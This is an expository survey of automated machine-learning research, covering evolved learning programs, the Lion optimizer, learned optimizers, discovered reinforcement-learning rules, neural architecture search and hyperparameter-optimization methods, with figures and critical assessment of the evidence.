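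The search starts with empty programs. In each cycle, it picks a few programs at random, copies the best one, usually mutates the copy, and removes the oldest program in the population. A mutation inserts or deletes an instruction, rewrites one whole function at random, or changes one argument of an instruction. To score a program, the computer runs Predict and Learn on each training example in turn, then runs Predict alone on validation examples.

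Good programs are rare in this space. For a simple linear problem, random search found about one acceptable program in ten million, even with the operations restricted and the program length fixed to suit the known solution. Evolution was five times as efficient on that problem, and its advantage grew on harder ones.

The best-known result is that evolution rediscovered backpropagation, the standard way of calculating gradients in a neural network. The researchers generated data from small two-layer networks with random weights. When they scored programs on only one such dataset, evolution found a program with that network's weights written into it. With 100 datasets, each needing different weights, the winning program had to learn the weights, and it did so by gradient descent. But people had fixed the outline of the answer beforehand, because the programs in this run could use only the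 operations that a two-layer network needs, in functions of the right length. The success rate is also unknown, since this was a single experiment.

A later experiment had fewer such hints. It used nearly all the operations, let the functions vary in length and scored programs on how well they distinguished pairs of object types in small photographs. It ran on 10,000 processes, which at the reported speeds would go through a calculated 9 to 43 trillion programs in five days, many of them duplicates. Of 20 such searches, 13 produced a program that beat a hand-designed two-layer network on new pairs of object types. The researchers then tuned the best program's constants and gave the hand-designed methods the same total computation for tuning. The best program scored 84.1% on the final test, against 82.2% for the two-layer network and 77.7% for a linear model.

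This is good evidence that the search worked by the standard it was tested against, since Real and colleagues reported the seven failures and matched the computation. That standard was low, however, because practitioners would use a convolutional network for photographs, and the search space couldn't express one. People had also fixed the three functions, their order and the rule that the program sees one example at a time. Afterwards, people had to work out by hand what the evolved code did and separate its tunable settings from accidents. For example, a program might compute its learning rate as the product of two unrelated quantities that happened to give a good value on the training tasks.

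The researchers also checked whether particular features of the evolved programs arose by chance. Starting from a working network, they ran 30 searches with ten passes through the training data and 30 with a hundred. A learning rate that shrinks over time, which people commonly use to train networks quickly, appeared in all 30 of the short-training searches and in three of the 30 longer ones.

### Lion

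Several of the same researchers then tried to find an algorithm that people would use. They limited the search to the optimizer, the part of training that turns a gradient into a change in the weights. In *Symbolic Discovery of Optimization Algorithms*, Chen, Liang and colleagues (2023) started every search from AdamW, the most common optimizer for large networks. AdamW keeps running averages of each weight's gradient and of the gradient's square, and uses the second average to scale the step.

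The optimizer they ended up with, Lion, keeps only one. With gradient $g_t$, running average $m_t$, weights $w_t$ and learning rate $\eta$, it computes

$$c_t = \beta_1 m_{t-1} + (1-\beta_1)\, g_t$$
$$w_t = w_{t-1} - \eta\,\big(\operatorname{sign}(c_t) + \lambda w_{t-1}\big)$$
$$m_t = \beta_2 m_{t-1} + (1-\beta_2)\, g_t$$

The defaults are $\beta_1 = 0.9$ and $\beta_2 = 0.99$. $\lambda$ sets the strength of a pull towards zero, which AdamW also has. Apart from that pull, every weight moves by the same amount at each step, and only the direction depends on the data. Dropping the second average saves memory.

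The program the search produced was messier. It also clipped the gradient, took its arcsine and computed a hyperbolic cosine that was never used. People removed these steps after checking that results didn't get worse, recognized that three of the lines together computed a sign, and merged two averaging steps into one. The merging involved some judgement. The program's constants, 0.899 and 1.109, multiply to a $\beta_2$ of about 0.997, which works out to averaging over about 330 recent steps. Rounded to 0.9 and 1.1, they give the published 0.99, which works out to about 100 steps.

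The search took the equivalent of about 3,000 days of computing on a single TPU v2, one of Google's chips for neural networks. On the small tasks used for scoring, it clearly beat random search and tuning AdamW's constants, even though each of those alternatives used four times as much computation. But programs that did well on small tasks did not reliably do well on large ones. In half of 50 runs, programs began early on to get better at the small tasks but worse at one about 500 times larger. The researchers therefore tested promising programs on increasingly large tasks and discarded those that fell behind.

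In Chen and colleagues' own tests, Lion raised the accuracy of the image model ViT-B/16 from 75.5% to 77.4%. The gain shrank to 0.65 points with strong data augmentation, and it was 0.1 points on ResNet-50, an older convolutional network. In language models of up to 7.5 billion parameters trained on a very large dataset, they saw no difference in how well the models predicted text, though the models trained with Lion did slightly better on a set of tasks.

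Independent comparisons on language models have mostly found that Lion and Adam perform about equally well. Zhao, Morwani and colleagues tuned both and got similar results (*Deconstructing What Makes a Good Optimizer for Language Models*, 2024). Wen, Hall and colleagues tuned each optimizer separately and found Lion close to AdamW (*Fantastic Pretraining Optimizers and Where to Find Them*, 2025). Muon did better than both, though its lead over AdamW shrank as the models grew. People designed Muon by hand, and it treats a layer's weights as a matrix instead of handling each number separately. Chen's search could hardly have found Muon, because the search's 45 functions did not include those needed for more advanced methods.

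Using the sign was not new either, since hand-designed optimizers had done so as early as 1993. The search did add a particular way of averaging, and removing it made Lion worse than every hand-designed optimizer in the comparison. *Evolving Deep Learning Optimizers* (2025) describes another evolutionary search that arrived at sign-based updates, combined with AdamW's scaling, but it scored candidates on runs of only 500 steps. The survey *Development of Deep Learning Optimizers* (2025) notes that using the sign can prevent some models from converging.

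### Optimizers that are trained networks

Andrychowicz, Denil and colleagues (2016), in *Learning to learn by gradient descent by gradient descent*, replaced the optimizer's formula with a small LSTM, like Hochreiter's. It receives the gradient for a weight and outputs the change to make:

$$\theta_{t+1} = \theta_t + g\big(\nabla f(\theta_t), \phi\big)$$

Here $f$ is the loss of the network being trained and $\phi$ holds the LSTM's own weights. Training the optimizer means running it for a number of steps, adding up the losses and using gradient descent to adjust $\phi$ to reduce their total. The trained optimizer beat hand-designed ones on its training tasks and similar ones. It still worked on a network with an extra layer, but failed on one with a different activation function.

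Google researchers tried to overcome this with scale. Training VeLO (Metz, Harrison and colleagues, 2022) on many kinds of network took 4,000 TPU-months, about 40 times as much chip time as the search for Lion, in a calculation that ignores differences between chips. Metz and colleagues reported that VeLO needed no tuning and usually beat a version of Adam tuned with a thousand trials per problem. On half of their test tasks, it was at least four times as fast as Adam with a tuned learning rate. They also found that it did worse on models and training runs much larger than those it had learned from.

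An independent team tested VeLO on a public optimizer benchmark and got much weaker results. According to *Is Scaling Learned Optimizers Worth It?* (2023), VeLO reduced the training loss no faster than competing optimizers and didn't reliably find better solutions. It also needs some tuning after all, because it must be given the number of training steps in advance, and that number affects the result enough that it has to be tuned for each problem. Lion is easier to inspect because its formula is short, and anyone can adjust its constants to suit a different kind of problem.

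### A discovered rule for reinforcement learning

In reinforcement learning, the learning procedure has more parts to discover. An agent usually learns to predict something, such as the reward it can expect, and uses the predictions to improve its choices. *Discovering Reinforcement Learning Algorithms* (2020) describes a method that learns both what to predict and how to learn from it. Two years later, *Discovered Policy Optimisation* still described attempts with very little built-in structure as unsuccessful. Its approach learned one function within a known family of algorithms. People then studied that function and wrote a simple formula based on it, much as people did with Lion.

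In *Discovering State-of-the-art Reinforcement Learning Algorithms* (2025), Oh, Farquhar and colleagues at Google DeepMind returned to the broader problem. Their agents output a choice of action and extra predictions whose meaning the researchers don't specify. A second network, which is the learning rule, takes in data on what happens to an agent and sets targets for all of these outputs. The agent then changes its weights to bring its outputs closer to the targets. The researchers run many agents in many environments and adjust the rule by gradient descent so that agents trained with it collect more reward.

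The version trained on 57 Atari games, Disco57, scored 13.86 on those games, higher than any hand-designed rule, according to *[Paper Notes] Discovering state-of-the-art reinforcement learning algorithms* (2026). The score is an average over the middle half of the results, on a scale where a human player gets 1. The rule's performance on other games is more informative, because it was developed on these 57. It also worked in ProcGen, Crafter and NetHack, three sets of games it had not seen, and a version trained on a wider range of environments did better still. Oh and colleagues found that some of the unspecified predictions anticipated large rewards and moments when the agent would become less certain what to do.

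This is stronger evidence than the 2001 experiments on quadratic functions, because the learned procedure beat the best human-designed ones on a benchmark that many people had worked on for a decade. People still chose the environments, designed both networks, and decided that agents would learn by moving towards targets. It is also unclear how much the result depended on this particular search method. Goldie, Wang and colleagues (2025) observed in *How Should We Meta-Learn Reinforcement Learning Algorithms?* that the field severely lacked comparisons between methods for discovering learning rules.

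## Large-compute architecture search, 2016–2019

NEAT evolved tiny networks. Between 2016 and 2019, researchers at Google Brain searched for architectures with millions of weights by training thousands of candidates on hundreds of chips at once. Some of the resulting networks matched or slightly beat the best hand-designed ones.

### A network that writes architectures

Zoph and Le (2016), in *Neural Architecture Search with Reinforcement Learning*, represented an architecture as a string of tokens that another network could generate one at a time. The candidates were convolutional networks, in which each layer slides small filters across the image and each filter responds to one local pattern. An LSTM, called the controller, chose a filter height, then a filter width, then a number of filters for each layer in turn. For each choice, it computed a probability for every option, sampled one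 and used the result as input for the next choice. It also chose which earlier layers should feed directly into each layer (skip connections).

A computer then builds the network that the string describes and trains it for 50 epochs (passes through the training data). The controller's reward is the cube of the network's accuracy on 5,000 validation photographs. Cubing increases the differences between good networks, so going from 95% to 96% accuracy raises the reward by 0.027 instead of 0.010.

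There is no way to differentiate a network's accuracy with respect to the controller's weights, so Zoph and Le used REINFORCE, a reinforcement-learning rule from 1992. It estimates which way to move the controller's weights $\theta_c$ from a batch of $m$ architectures:

$$\frac{1}{m}\sum_{k=1}^{m}(R_k-b)\,\nabla_{\theta_c}\log p_k$$

Here $p_k$ is the probability that the controller writes the string for architecture $k$, the product of the probabilities of its separate choices. $R_k$ is the reward for that architecture, and $b$ is a baseline, a running average of earlier results. The rule makes an architecture's choices more likely if its reward is above the baseline and less likely if it is below.

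Suppose the controller makes only one choice, a filter width of 1, 3, 5 or 7. Its scores for the four options all start at zero, so each option has a probability of 25%. It samples width 5, and the network reaches 90% accuracy, so the reward is 0.9³ = 0.729. If the baseline is 0.629, the advantage is 0.1. The gradient of the log-probability is +0.75 for the score of width 5 and −0.25 for each of the others. With a step size of 1, the scores become 0.075 and −0.025, and the probability of width 5 rises to 26.9%. If the network had reached only 80%, the reward would have been 0.512 and the probability would have fallen to 22.9%. Without the baseline, even 80% accuracy would have made width 5 more likely. The updates would still favor better options on average, but the gradient estimate would be much noisier.

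The real controller made many choices per architecture and took far smaller steps. Zoph and Le trained 800 networks at a time on 800 GPUs, and 12,800 in all. Their headline result on CIFAR-10 was an error rate of 3.65%, which they compared with 3.74% for a version of DenseNet, a recent hand-designed network. Their own table of results also has a better DenseNet:

| Network | Weights | Test error |
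|---|---|---|
| DenseNet | 7.0 million | 4.10% |
| Searched network | 7.1 million | 4.47% |
| Larger DenseNet | 27.2 million | 3.74% |
| Searched network with 40 more filters per layer | 37.4 million | 3.65% |
| DenseNet-BC | 25.6 million | 3.46% |

At about seven million weights, the hand-designed network performed better than the searched one. The searched network's error fell from 4.47% to 3.65% because people widened every layer after the search. Zoph and Le considered the comparison with DenseNet-BC inexact because DenseNet-BC saves weights with a kind of layer they had not used.

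People also listed the permitted filter sizes and numbers of filters, and fixed the activation function and the normalization. A schedule set the depth, starting at six layers and adding two after every 1,600 candidates. For the networks in the table, people chose where to put two pooling layers, which shrink the image. They also had the controller design these networks in blocks of three layers at a time. The training settings came from the DenseNet paper. After the search, a small grid search tuned the best network's learning rate, weight decay and two other settings.

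The same method did better on text. Zoph and Le searched a space of about 6 × 10¹⁶ designs for the repeating unit of a recurrent network that predicts the next word in the Penn Treebank, a small collection of newspaper text. Their best model had a perplexity (a measure of prediction error; lower is better) of 62.4, against 66.0 for the previous best. A version with about as many weights as that earlier model reached 64.0. They reported a comparison with random search only for this task, and random search found worse designs.

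### Evolution from a single layer

*Large-Scale Evolution of Image Classifiers* (Real, Moore and colleagues, 2017) describes a search designed to involve people as little as possible. Each run started with 1,000 one-layer networks that had no convolutions and classified photographs very badly. Each of 250 computers repeatedly picked two networks at random, deleted the less accurate one, and made a copy of the other with one random change. The researchers chose eleven kinds of change to resemble what a human designer might try, including inserting a layer, removing a skip connection and altering the learning rate. Each copy kept its parent's weights wherever they still fitted, so training accumulated over generations and the final network needed no retraining.

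Five runs on CIFAR-10 reached an average test accuracy of 94.1%, with a standard deviation of 0.4 points. The network with the highest validation accuracy scored 94.6% on the test set, while the best DenseNet in the paper's comparison scored 96.7%. The search space had no fixed limit on depth and contained at least one better hand-designed network, a Wide ResNet that scored 96.0%. Evolution could in principle have found that network, but it got stuck at less accurate ones.

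A run without selection reached only 87.3% accuracy on the same hardware in the same time. This comparison overstates the benefit of evolution over random search, because random changes mostly produced small networks that trained quickly. The run without selection therefore spent much of its time setting up networks, and did only about 1/450 as much computation on training and validation.

### Searching for a cell

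Searching on CIFAR-10 already took a lot of compute, and ImageNet, the main test for image classifiers, was much larger, with 1.2 million training photographs in 1,000 classes. In *Learning Transferable Architectures for Scalable Image Recognition*, Zoph, Vasudevan and colleagues (2017) avoided searching on ImageNet by using the search to design a small block, or cell, that people could stack to make a network of any size. Hand-designed networks such as ResNet and Inception already consisted of repeated blocks.

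A cell receives the outputs of the two cells before it and builds five new results from them, one after another. For each result, the controller

1. picks two inputs from those outputs and the results so far,
2. picks an operation to apply to each input, and
3. decides whether to add the two outcomes or join them side by side.

The cell's output joins every result that no later step has used. The search produces a normal cell, which keeps the image's height and width, and a reduction cell, which halves them. People then choose how many cells to stack and how many filters to use.

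The 13 operations were common in hand-designed networks. Multiplying the options gives about 5 × 10³⁶ possible sequences of choices for the two cells, although many describe the same network. The search tried 20,000 of these sequences, training each as a small network for 20 epochs, and then trained the best 250 fully. This took four days on 500 GPUs, or 2,000 GPU-days. *ASAP* (2019), which proposes a search that needs less compute, lists 1,800 GPU-days, consistent with the 450 GPUs in the original paper's appendix. Zoph and colleagues report that the 2016 search used 800 GPUs for 28 days, or 22,400 GPU-days, on slower chips.

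They then stacked the best cells into a larger network, NASNet-A, and trained it from scratch on ImageNet. It classified 82.7% of test images correctly, 1.2 percentage points more than the best published hand-designed network. SENet, an unpublished hand-designed network at the time, had the same accuracy but needed 42.3 billion multiply-adds per image, compared with 23.8 billion for NASNet-A. The advantage was clearer among networks small enough for a phone, where a version of NASNet scored 74.0%, compared with 70.9% for the hand-designed ShuffleNet, with about the same computation.

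The transfer from CIFAR-10 to ImageNet is the strongest part of this evidence, because it shows that a search on a proxy task that needs little compute can find a design that works on a much harder task. The CIFAR-10 record, an error of 2.40% against the previous best of 2.56%, depended partly on cutout, a training technique that hides random squares of each image. Both networks used it. Without it, NASNet-A had an error of 2.97%, slightly worse than the 2.86% of a hand-designed network of similar size.

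The reinforcement-learning search also beat random search in the same space by more than one percentage point after short training runs. Zoph and colleagues noted that this gap was smaller than in the 2016 work and took it as a sign that their search space was good.

### Aging evolution

Real, Aggarwal and colleagues (2018), in *Regularized Evolution for Image Classifier Architecture Search*, kept NASNet's type of cell, with a slightly shorter list of operations, and replaced the controller with the simple kind of evolutionary search that AutoML-Zero later used:

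1. Train 100 random architectures and record their validation accuracy.
2. Draw 25 at random from the population and take the most accurate as the parent.
3. Copy the parent and make one random change, either redirecting one connection inside a cell or replacing one operation. (About one time in 20, leave the copy unchanged.)
4. Train the copy from scratch and add it to the population.
5. Remove the oldest network, however accurate it is.

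Steps 2 to 5 repeat until the search has trained 20,000 networks, and the most accurate one of all wins.

The standard method removes the worst network in the sample, so a network that scored well by luck can stay for the whole search and have many descendants. Aging removes the oldest network instead, so a lucky one lasts for only 100 cycles. If it is the best of the 100, it becomes the parent in about 22% of cycles (the chance that 25 draws include it), but its design survives only if copies of it also score well when trained afresh. In small tests, aging usually gave better results than the standard method.

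"Regularized Evolution for Image Classifier Architecture Search" was the first controlled comparison of search methods for image classifiers. Real and colleagues ran evolution, reinforcement learning and random search five times each, with the same search space, training code and number of candidates. They first tuned evolution with five configurations and reinforcement learning with eight learning rates, and left those runs out of the results. Evolution improved faster at first, reaching half of its eventual accuracy in roughly half the time. By the end, it matched reinforcement learning in accuracy with networks that needed less computation, and both beat random search. In smaller tests on other datasets and search spaces, evolution was also at least as accurate as reinforcement learning.

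The best evolved network, AmoebaNet-A, scored 82.8% on ImageNet at about NASNet-A's size, so changing the search method barely changed the result. Enlarging the network until the hardware ran out of memory raised the score to a record 83.9%. That version had 469 million weights, and the paper's comparison includes no hand-designed network close to that size. The comparison also omits SENet, whose 82.7% came from a different version of the dataset. The researchers attributed only 0.3 points of ImageNet accuracy to ScheduledDropPath, a training technique introduced with NASNet, so it explains only a small part of the lead over older hand-designed networks.

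### Starting from the Transformer

*The Evolved Transformer* (So, Liang and Le, 2019) applied evolution to the Transformer, the hand-designed architecture behind today's language models. They searched directly on English-to-German translation because they had found no smaller task that predicted performance well enough. Fully training one standard Transformer on this task took ten hours on a single TPU.

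"The Evolved Transformer" used a search space of about 7 × 10¹¹⁵ models, designed to include the Transformer so that the starting population could consist of copies of it. The search saved computation by stopping weak candidates early, a method called progressive dynamic hurdles. Each of the first 5,000 candidates trained for 60,000 steps. The average score of the current population then became a hurdle, and later candidates that cleared it trained for another 60,000 steps. After another 5,000 candidates, a second hurdle was added, and those that cleared it trained for 120,000 more. Of 15,000 candidates, over 13,000 never passed the first hurdle, which cut the total from 3.6 billion training steps to 979 million.

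So and colleagues tested both ideas in smaller searches, running each set-up three times. Searches that started from the Transformer and used hurdles reached an average perplexity of 4.50. Without hurdles, the averages ranged from 4.53 to 4.61 for the same computation. Searches that started from random architectures averaged 5.23, worse than the Transformer's own 4.75. With that budget, the search improved a good human design but did not find one as good from a random start.

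The Evolved Transformer's main change was to add wide convolutions in parallel branches near the bottom of both halves of the network, the encoder that reads the sentence and the decoder that writes the translation. The upper parts stayed almost the same. *Applying AutoML to Transformer Architectures* (So, 2019) points out that the branches appeared independently in each half.

On the task used for the search, the new design scored 0.7 BLEU higher than the Transformer at about 7 million weights, 0.5 higher at about 60 million and 0.2 higher at over 200 million. (BLEU runs from 0 to 100 and measures how closely a translation matches human ones.) A deeper version with 218 million weights set a record of 29.8, compared with 29.7 for a hand-designed convolutional model. *Memory-Efficient Differentiable Transformer Architecture Search* (2021) puts the cost of the search at up to $150,000. Researchers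 later disputed a widely quoted estimate of the search's carbon emissions.

### What a single search can establish

| Search | Computation | Candidates | Best result against the best hand design |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zoph and Le | 22,400 GPU-days | 12,800 | 0.19 points more error on CIFAR-10 |
| Real and colleagues, 2017 | 9 × 10¹⁹ operations per run | population of 1,000, constantly renewed | 2.1 points less accurate on CIFAR-10 |
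| NASNet-A | 1,800–2,000 GPU-days | 20,000 | equal on ImageNet |
| AmoebaNet-A | about 3,150 GPU-days per run | 20,000 per run | 0.1 points more accurate on ImageNet |
| Evolved Transformer | about 1,360 TPU-days | 15,000 | 0.1 BLEU higher |

The last two computation figures were calculated from the reported hardware and training times, and days on different kinds of chip are not equivalent. The AmoebaNet row uses the version close to NASNet in size. Both ImageNet rows use SENet as the hand-designed network, though it needed considerably more computation per image than either searched network.

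A single successful search shows that a machine can find a network of a given quality in a given search space. Researchers can then check the network by retraining it, which takes fairly little compute. For example, So and colleagues trained the Evolved Transformer and the standard Transformer 10 to 15 times at each size. At about 60 million weights, the Evolved Transformer scored half a BLEU point higher, a gap several times the variation between runs. This is good evidence that the new architecture was better at that size, even though they ran the main search only once and lowered its mutation rate partway through.

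A single run gives much weaker evidence about the search method, because a repeat might end with a different network. The results of the five identical evolution runs in 2017 had a standard deviation of 0.4 points. If Zoph and Le's searches varied as much, luck could easily account for their 0.09-point lead over the larger DenseNet. One run also can't show whether random search would have found an equally good network, and repeating both methods takes a lot of compute. The 15 runs behind the AmoebaNet comparison used about 47,000 GPU-days, or 129 years on a single GPU. Few groups outside Google had that much compute, so most later tests against random search used less compute to score candidates.

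## Comparisons of hyperparameter optimization methods

Training a small classifier a few hundred times takes far less computation than Google's architecture searches did, so researchers could repeat hyperparameter searches many times and compare methods directly. The first widely cited comparison was between the two simplest methods.

### Grid search and random search

In 2007 Hugo Larochelle and colleagues used grid search to tune seven settings of small neural networks on eight sets of images, with about 100 training runs per dataset. Bergstra and Bengio (2012), in *Random Search for Hyper-Parameter Optimization*, searched the same settings at random and matched or beat the grids with eight runs. They then added preprocessing options, many of them harmful. Random search needed 32 runs to beat the grids consistently in this larger space, but with 64 runs it found better networks than it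 had in the smaller one.

Grids waste runs when only a few settings matter, as in the earlier example with nine runs. To check whether real problems are like this, Bergstra and Bengio fitted a statistical model to their results. On each dataset, only one to four of the seven settings had much effect. The learning rate always mattered, but the other important settings varied, with the strength of regularization mattering on one dataset and the number of hidden neurons on another, so nobody could have known in advance which settings needed a fine grid.

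The chance that random search finds a good configuration is easy to calculate. If good configurations make up a share $p$ of the search space, one draw misses them with probability $1-p$, and $T$ independent draws all miss with probability $(1-p)^T$. The chance of at least one hit is therefore

$$1-(1-p)^T$$

With 60 runs, random search has a $1 - 0.95^{60}$, or about 95%, chance of trying at least one configuration in the best 5% of the space, whether there are two hyperparameters or two hundred. Reaching the best 1% with the same probability takes 299 runs. But a configuration in the best 5% may still be bad. If only one configuration in 10,000 trains well, 60 runs have a 0.6% chance of finding one that does.

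Random search did less well on deep belief networks, an older kind of multi-layer network with up to 32 settings. Larochelle's team had tuned these by hand with small grids, using an average of 41 runs per dataset. With 128 runs, random search found a better network on one dataset, an equally good one on four and a worse one on three. Larochelle's team had adjusted their search as results came in and applied what they learned on earlier datasets to later ones.

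### Bayesian optimization

Bayesian optimization also uses earlier results to choose the next run. It repeats three steps:

1. Fit a surrogate, a statistical model that predicts the loss of any untried configuration and how uncertain that prediction is.
2. Use the surrogate to find the configuration that looks most worth trying.
3. Train with that configuration and add the result to the data.

The usual surrogate is a Gaussian process, which assumes that similar configurations have similar losses. Its uncertainty is small near configurations that the search has tried and larger elsewhere. A common measure of what is worth trying is expected improvement, the average amount by which a configuration would beat the best loss so far, counting a worse result as zero. For a configuration $x$ with predicted loss $\mu(x)$ and standard deviation $\sigma(x)$, it is

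$$\mathrm{EI}(x)=\sigma(x)\big[\gamma\,\Phi(\gamma)+\phi(\gamma)\big],\qquad \gamma=\frac{f_{\text{best}}-\mu(x)}{\sigma(x)}$$

where $f_{\text{best}}$ is the best loss so far, and $\Phi$ and $\phi$ are the cumulative distribution and density of the standard normal distribution.

Suppose the best loss so far is 0.30. The surrogate predicts a loss of 0.31 for candidate A, with a standard deviation of 0.05, and 0.29 for candidate B, with a standard deviation of 0.005. The expected improvement is about 0.015 for A ($\gamma = -0.2$) and about 0.010 for B ($\gamma = 2$). The search therefore tries A, although its predicted loss is worse than the current best, because A has a fair chance of a large gain while B will almost certainly give a small one.

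In *Practical Bayesian Optimization of Machine Learning Algorithms*, Snoek, Larochelle and Adams (2012) used Bayesian optimization to tune nine settings of a convolutional network for CIFAR-10. An expert had tuned the network by hand to a test error of 18%, which matched the best published result without data augmentation. Bayesian optimization reduced the error to 14.98%, with a learning rate about 100 times smaller than the expert's. This shows that the expert had missed much better settings, but not which approach needs fewer runs, because the comparison omits how many the expert used.

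Their test on a model that finds topics in documents is better evidence on efficiency. An earlier team had tuned the model with a grid of 288 configurations, each taking five to ten hours to train. Averaged over 100 repeats, Bayesian optimization found a better configuration with a fraction of the training runs when it could choose values between the grid points.

Bayesian optimization also has its own settings. Snoek and colleagues found that a common default for the Gaussian process assumed an unrealistically smooth loss, and that this choice significantly affected the results. Fitting a Gaussian process to $n$ results also takes time proportional to $n^3$, which is a problem with thousands of runs. *Scalable Bayesian Optimization Using Deep Neural Networks* (2015) replaced the Gaussian process with a neural network and ran 40 training jobs at once. The tuned classifier had an error of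 6.37% on CIFAR-10, but it also used a newer architecture, so tuning can account for only part of that result.

### TPE, SMAC and CMA-ES

A standard Gaussian process needs a measure of distance between any two configurations, which is awkward to define when some settings exist only if others take certain values. For example, the width of a third layer means nothing in a network with two layers. *Algorithms for Hyper-Parameter Optimization* (Bergstra, Bardenet and colleagues, 2011) introduced the tree-structured Parzen estimator (TPE), which handles such cases more naturally.

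TPE models where good configurations lie instead of predicting the loss directly. It fits one probability density, $\ell(x)$, to the best 15% of the configurations tried so far and another, $g(x)$, to the rest. It then draws 100 candidates from $\ell$ and tries the one with the highest ratio $\ell(x)/g(x)$, which under this model has the highest expected improvement. For example, if learning rates near 0.01 account for 40% of the good runs and 10% of the others, their ratio is 4.

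SMAC (Sequential Model-based Algorithm Configuration) predicts the loss using a random forest, a collection of decision trees, as its surrogate. The average of the trees' predictions gives the expected loss, and the spread of their predictions indicates the uncertainty. Trees also handle non-numerical choices well, such as the type of optimizer.

CMA-ES (covariance matrix adaptation evolution strategy) samples a population of configurations from a normal distribution, then shifts the distribution towards the better ones and stretches it in the directions where they lie. It doesn't use a surrogate model, and it suits problems where all the hyperparameters are numeric and each trial is quick.

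Bergstra and colleagues compared TPE and a Gaussian process with random search and Larochelle's hand-tuning on two datasets that had proved difficult for random search. The networks had to recognize convex shapes in the first dataset and rotated digits on photographic backgrounds in the second. The table shows the test error of the best deep belief network from each search.

| Search | Runs allowed or used | Convex shapes | Rotated digits |
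|---|---|---|---|
| Random search | 200 | 18.97% | 50.52% |
| Experts, by hand | 82 and 27 | 18.63% | 47.39% |
| Gaussian process | 200 | 16.70% | 47.08% |
| TPE | 200 | 14.13% | 44.55% |

Both automated methods took about 80 runs to match the experts, who needed only a third as many on the digits. TPE's lead over the Gaussian process is less certain because each method ran only once per dataset. TPE was also the only automated method that could try values outside the starting range.

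### The 2020 black-box optimization challenge

A competition at the NeurIPS conference in 2020 tested many more methods under the same conditions. Turner, Eriksson and colleagues (2021) report the results in *Bayesian Optimization is Superior to Random Search for Machine Learning Hyperparameter Tuning*. The 65 teams submitted programs that tuned standard models, such as random forests and small neural networks. Each program could try eight configurations in each of 16 rounds per problem, 128 in all. The final ranking used 60 hidden problems on which each team's program could compete only once. A score of 0 meant doing no better than a single random guess, and 100 meant always finding the best known configuration.

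| Method | Score | Random-search runs needed for the same score |
|---|---|---|
| Random search | 75.8 | 128 |
| CMA-ES (pycma package) | 78.7 | 220 |
| TPE (Hyperopt package) | 82.4 | 477 |
| Gaussian process (GPyOpt package) | 85.4 | 978 |
| Gaussian process (Scikit-Optimize package) | 88.1 | 2,114 |
| TuRBO | 88.9 | 2,756 |
| NVIDIA's entry | 92.9 | 12,089 |
| Huawei's winning entry | 93.5 | 15,512 |

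Sixty-one teams beat random search, and all of the top 20 used surrogate models. The organizers ran the top 20 programs 100 times on each problem to rule out luck. TPE did worse than the Gaussian processes this time, but this result doesn't contradict the one on deep belief networks, because these problems had few settings and the table compares each package's defaults.

Random search needed about 121 times as many runs as Huawei's program to reach the same score. The ratio is so large partly because random search improves slowly once it has found the easy gains. With 128 runs each, Huawei's program scored 93.5 and random search scored 75.8. These scores measured validation performance, so they could include some of the overtuning that Schneider and colleagues later studied.

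NVIDIA's second-place entry took half of its suggestions from TuRBO and half from Scikit-Optimize, two free packages that the organizers had supplied as examples. TuRBO fits its Gaussian process only to a region around the best point so far. It often did very well but sometimes got stuck, and Scikit-Optimize made up for those failures. Every team in the top ten combined methods in some way.

The organizers hid the hyperparameter names in the main contest so that programs could not reuse values that had worked on similar problems. When they reran all the programs with the names visible, several teams that had prepared such values as starting points improved greatly. Reusing values this way is a simple form of meta-learning, and it helped even when the earlier problems were only loosely related.

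### Tuning AlphaGo

Bayesian optimization also contributed to AlphaGo, the DeepMind program that beat the Go champion Lee Sedol in 2016. *Bayesian Optimization in AlphaGo* (Chen, Huang and colleagues, 2018) describes how the team used it to tune game-playing settings, such as how widely to search for moves. The team already had reliable ways to tune the neural networks but knew less about tuning these settings.

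The team first tried a grid search, tuning one hyperparameter at a time. Testing a single value took 1,000 games, or about 6.7 hours on 400 GPUs, so testing five values for each of six hyperparameters would have taken more than a week. With Bayesian optimization, they played only 50 games per candidate. A win rate measured over 50 games has a standard error of about seven percentage points, but the team gave the surrogate model an estimate of this noise so that it could combine many rough measurements.

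In two rounds before the match, tuning the search settings raised AlphaGo's win rate against the untuned version from 50% to 63.2% in one round and 64.4% in the other. Tuning a formula for the time spent on each move gave a win rate of 66.5% against a version that always took 30 seconds. Because the settings depended on each other, adjusting one or even two at a time could not find some of the best values.

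These are large gains on a real project, but the case study includes no comparison with random search, and games against an earlier version may not predict results against other opponents. People also did part of the work, writing the formulas whose constants the program tuned and rewriting one formula to separate two constants after a plot showed that they moved together. The tuned settings gave less and less weight to quick simulated games, which eventually led the team to drop those games from AlphaGo.

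### Stopping weak runs early

Playing fewer games made each measurement in the AlphaGo project quicker but noisier. When training a network, one can save computation by looking at its validation loss before training ends. Successive halving gives every configuration a short run, discards the worst half, gives the survivors a longer run and repeats. Many versions keep only the best third. Starting with 27 configurations, this gives

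$$27\times1 + 9\times3 + 3\times9 + 1\times27 = 108$$

epochs, compared with $27 \times 27 = 729$ for training all of them fully. If the survivors continue from their saved weights instead of starting again, the total falls to 81.

The risk is discarding a configuration that starts slowly but would have finished best. A small learning rate, for example, may look bad after one epoch and good after 27. Training fewer configurations for longer reduces this risk, but one doesn't know in advance what balance between the number of configurations and the training time will work.

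Li, Jamieson and colleagues (2016), in *Hyperband*, handle this by trying several balances in turn. For a maximum of 27 epochs, their formula gives four rounds of successive halving:

| Starting configurations | First check after | Total epochs |
|---|---|---|
| 27 | 1 epoch | 108 |
| 12 | 3 epochs | 99 |
| 6 | 9 epochs | 108 |
| 4 | 27 epochs | 108 |

Hyperband tries 49 configurations in 423 epochs, enough for ordinary random search to fully train only 15. Its last round is ordinary random search, which trains every configuration fully and so can find good ones that improve slowly at first. Li and colleagues reported that Hyperband was 5 to 30 times as fast as popular Bayesian methods on a range of problems. Those methods trained every configuration to the end, so the comparison mainly measures the benefit of stopping early.

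Successive halving wastes time when many computers share the work, because they must all wait for the slowest run before the next stage can start. ASHA (asynchronous successive halving), from *A System for Massively Parallel Hyperparameter Tuning* (2018), avoids this by promoting a configuration as soon as it ranks in the top share of those finished so far. *Optimizing Hyperparameters with Conformal Quantile Regression* (2023) points out that ASHA therefore sometimes promotes a configuration that would not have ranked high enough after all the runs had finished. This wastes some runs, but ASHA still often does much better than the synchronous methods, according to the survey *Hyperparameter Optimization in Machine Learning* (2024).

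Hyperband and ASHA choose their configurations at random. BOHB (Bayesian optimization with Hyperband) starts the same way, then uses a surrogate model to propose configurations once it has enough results. *Hyperparameter optimization in deep multi-target prediction* (2022) cites experiments by BOHB's developers in which BOHB beat random and grid search. Hyperband is a more informative baseline, since beating it would show what the surrogate model adds.

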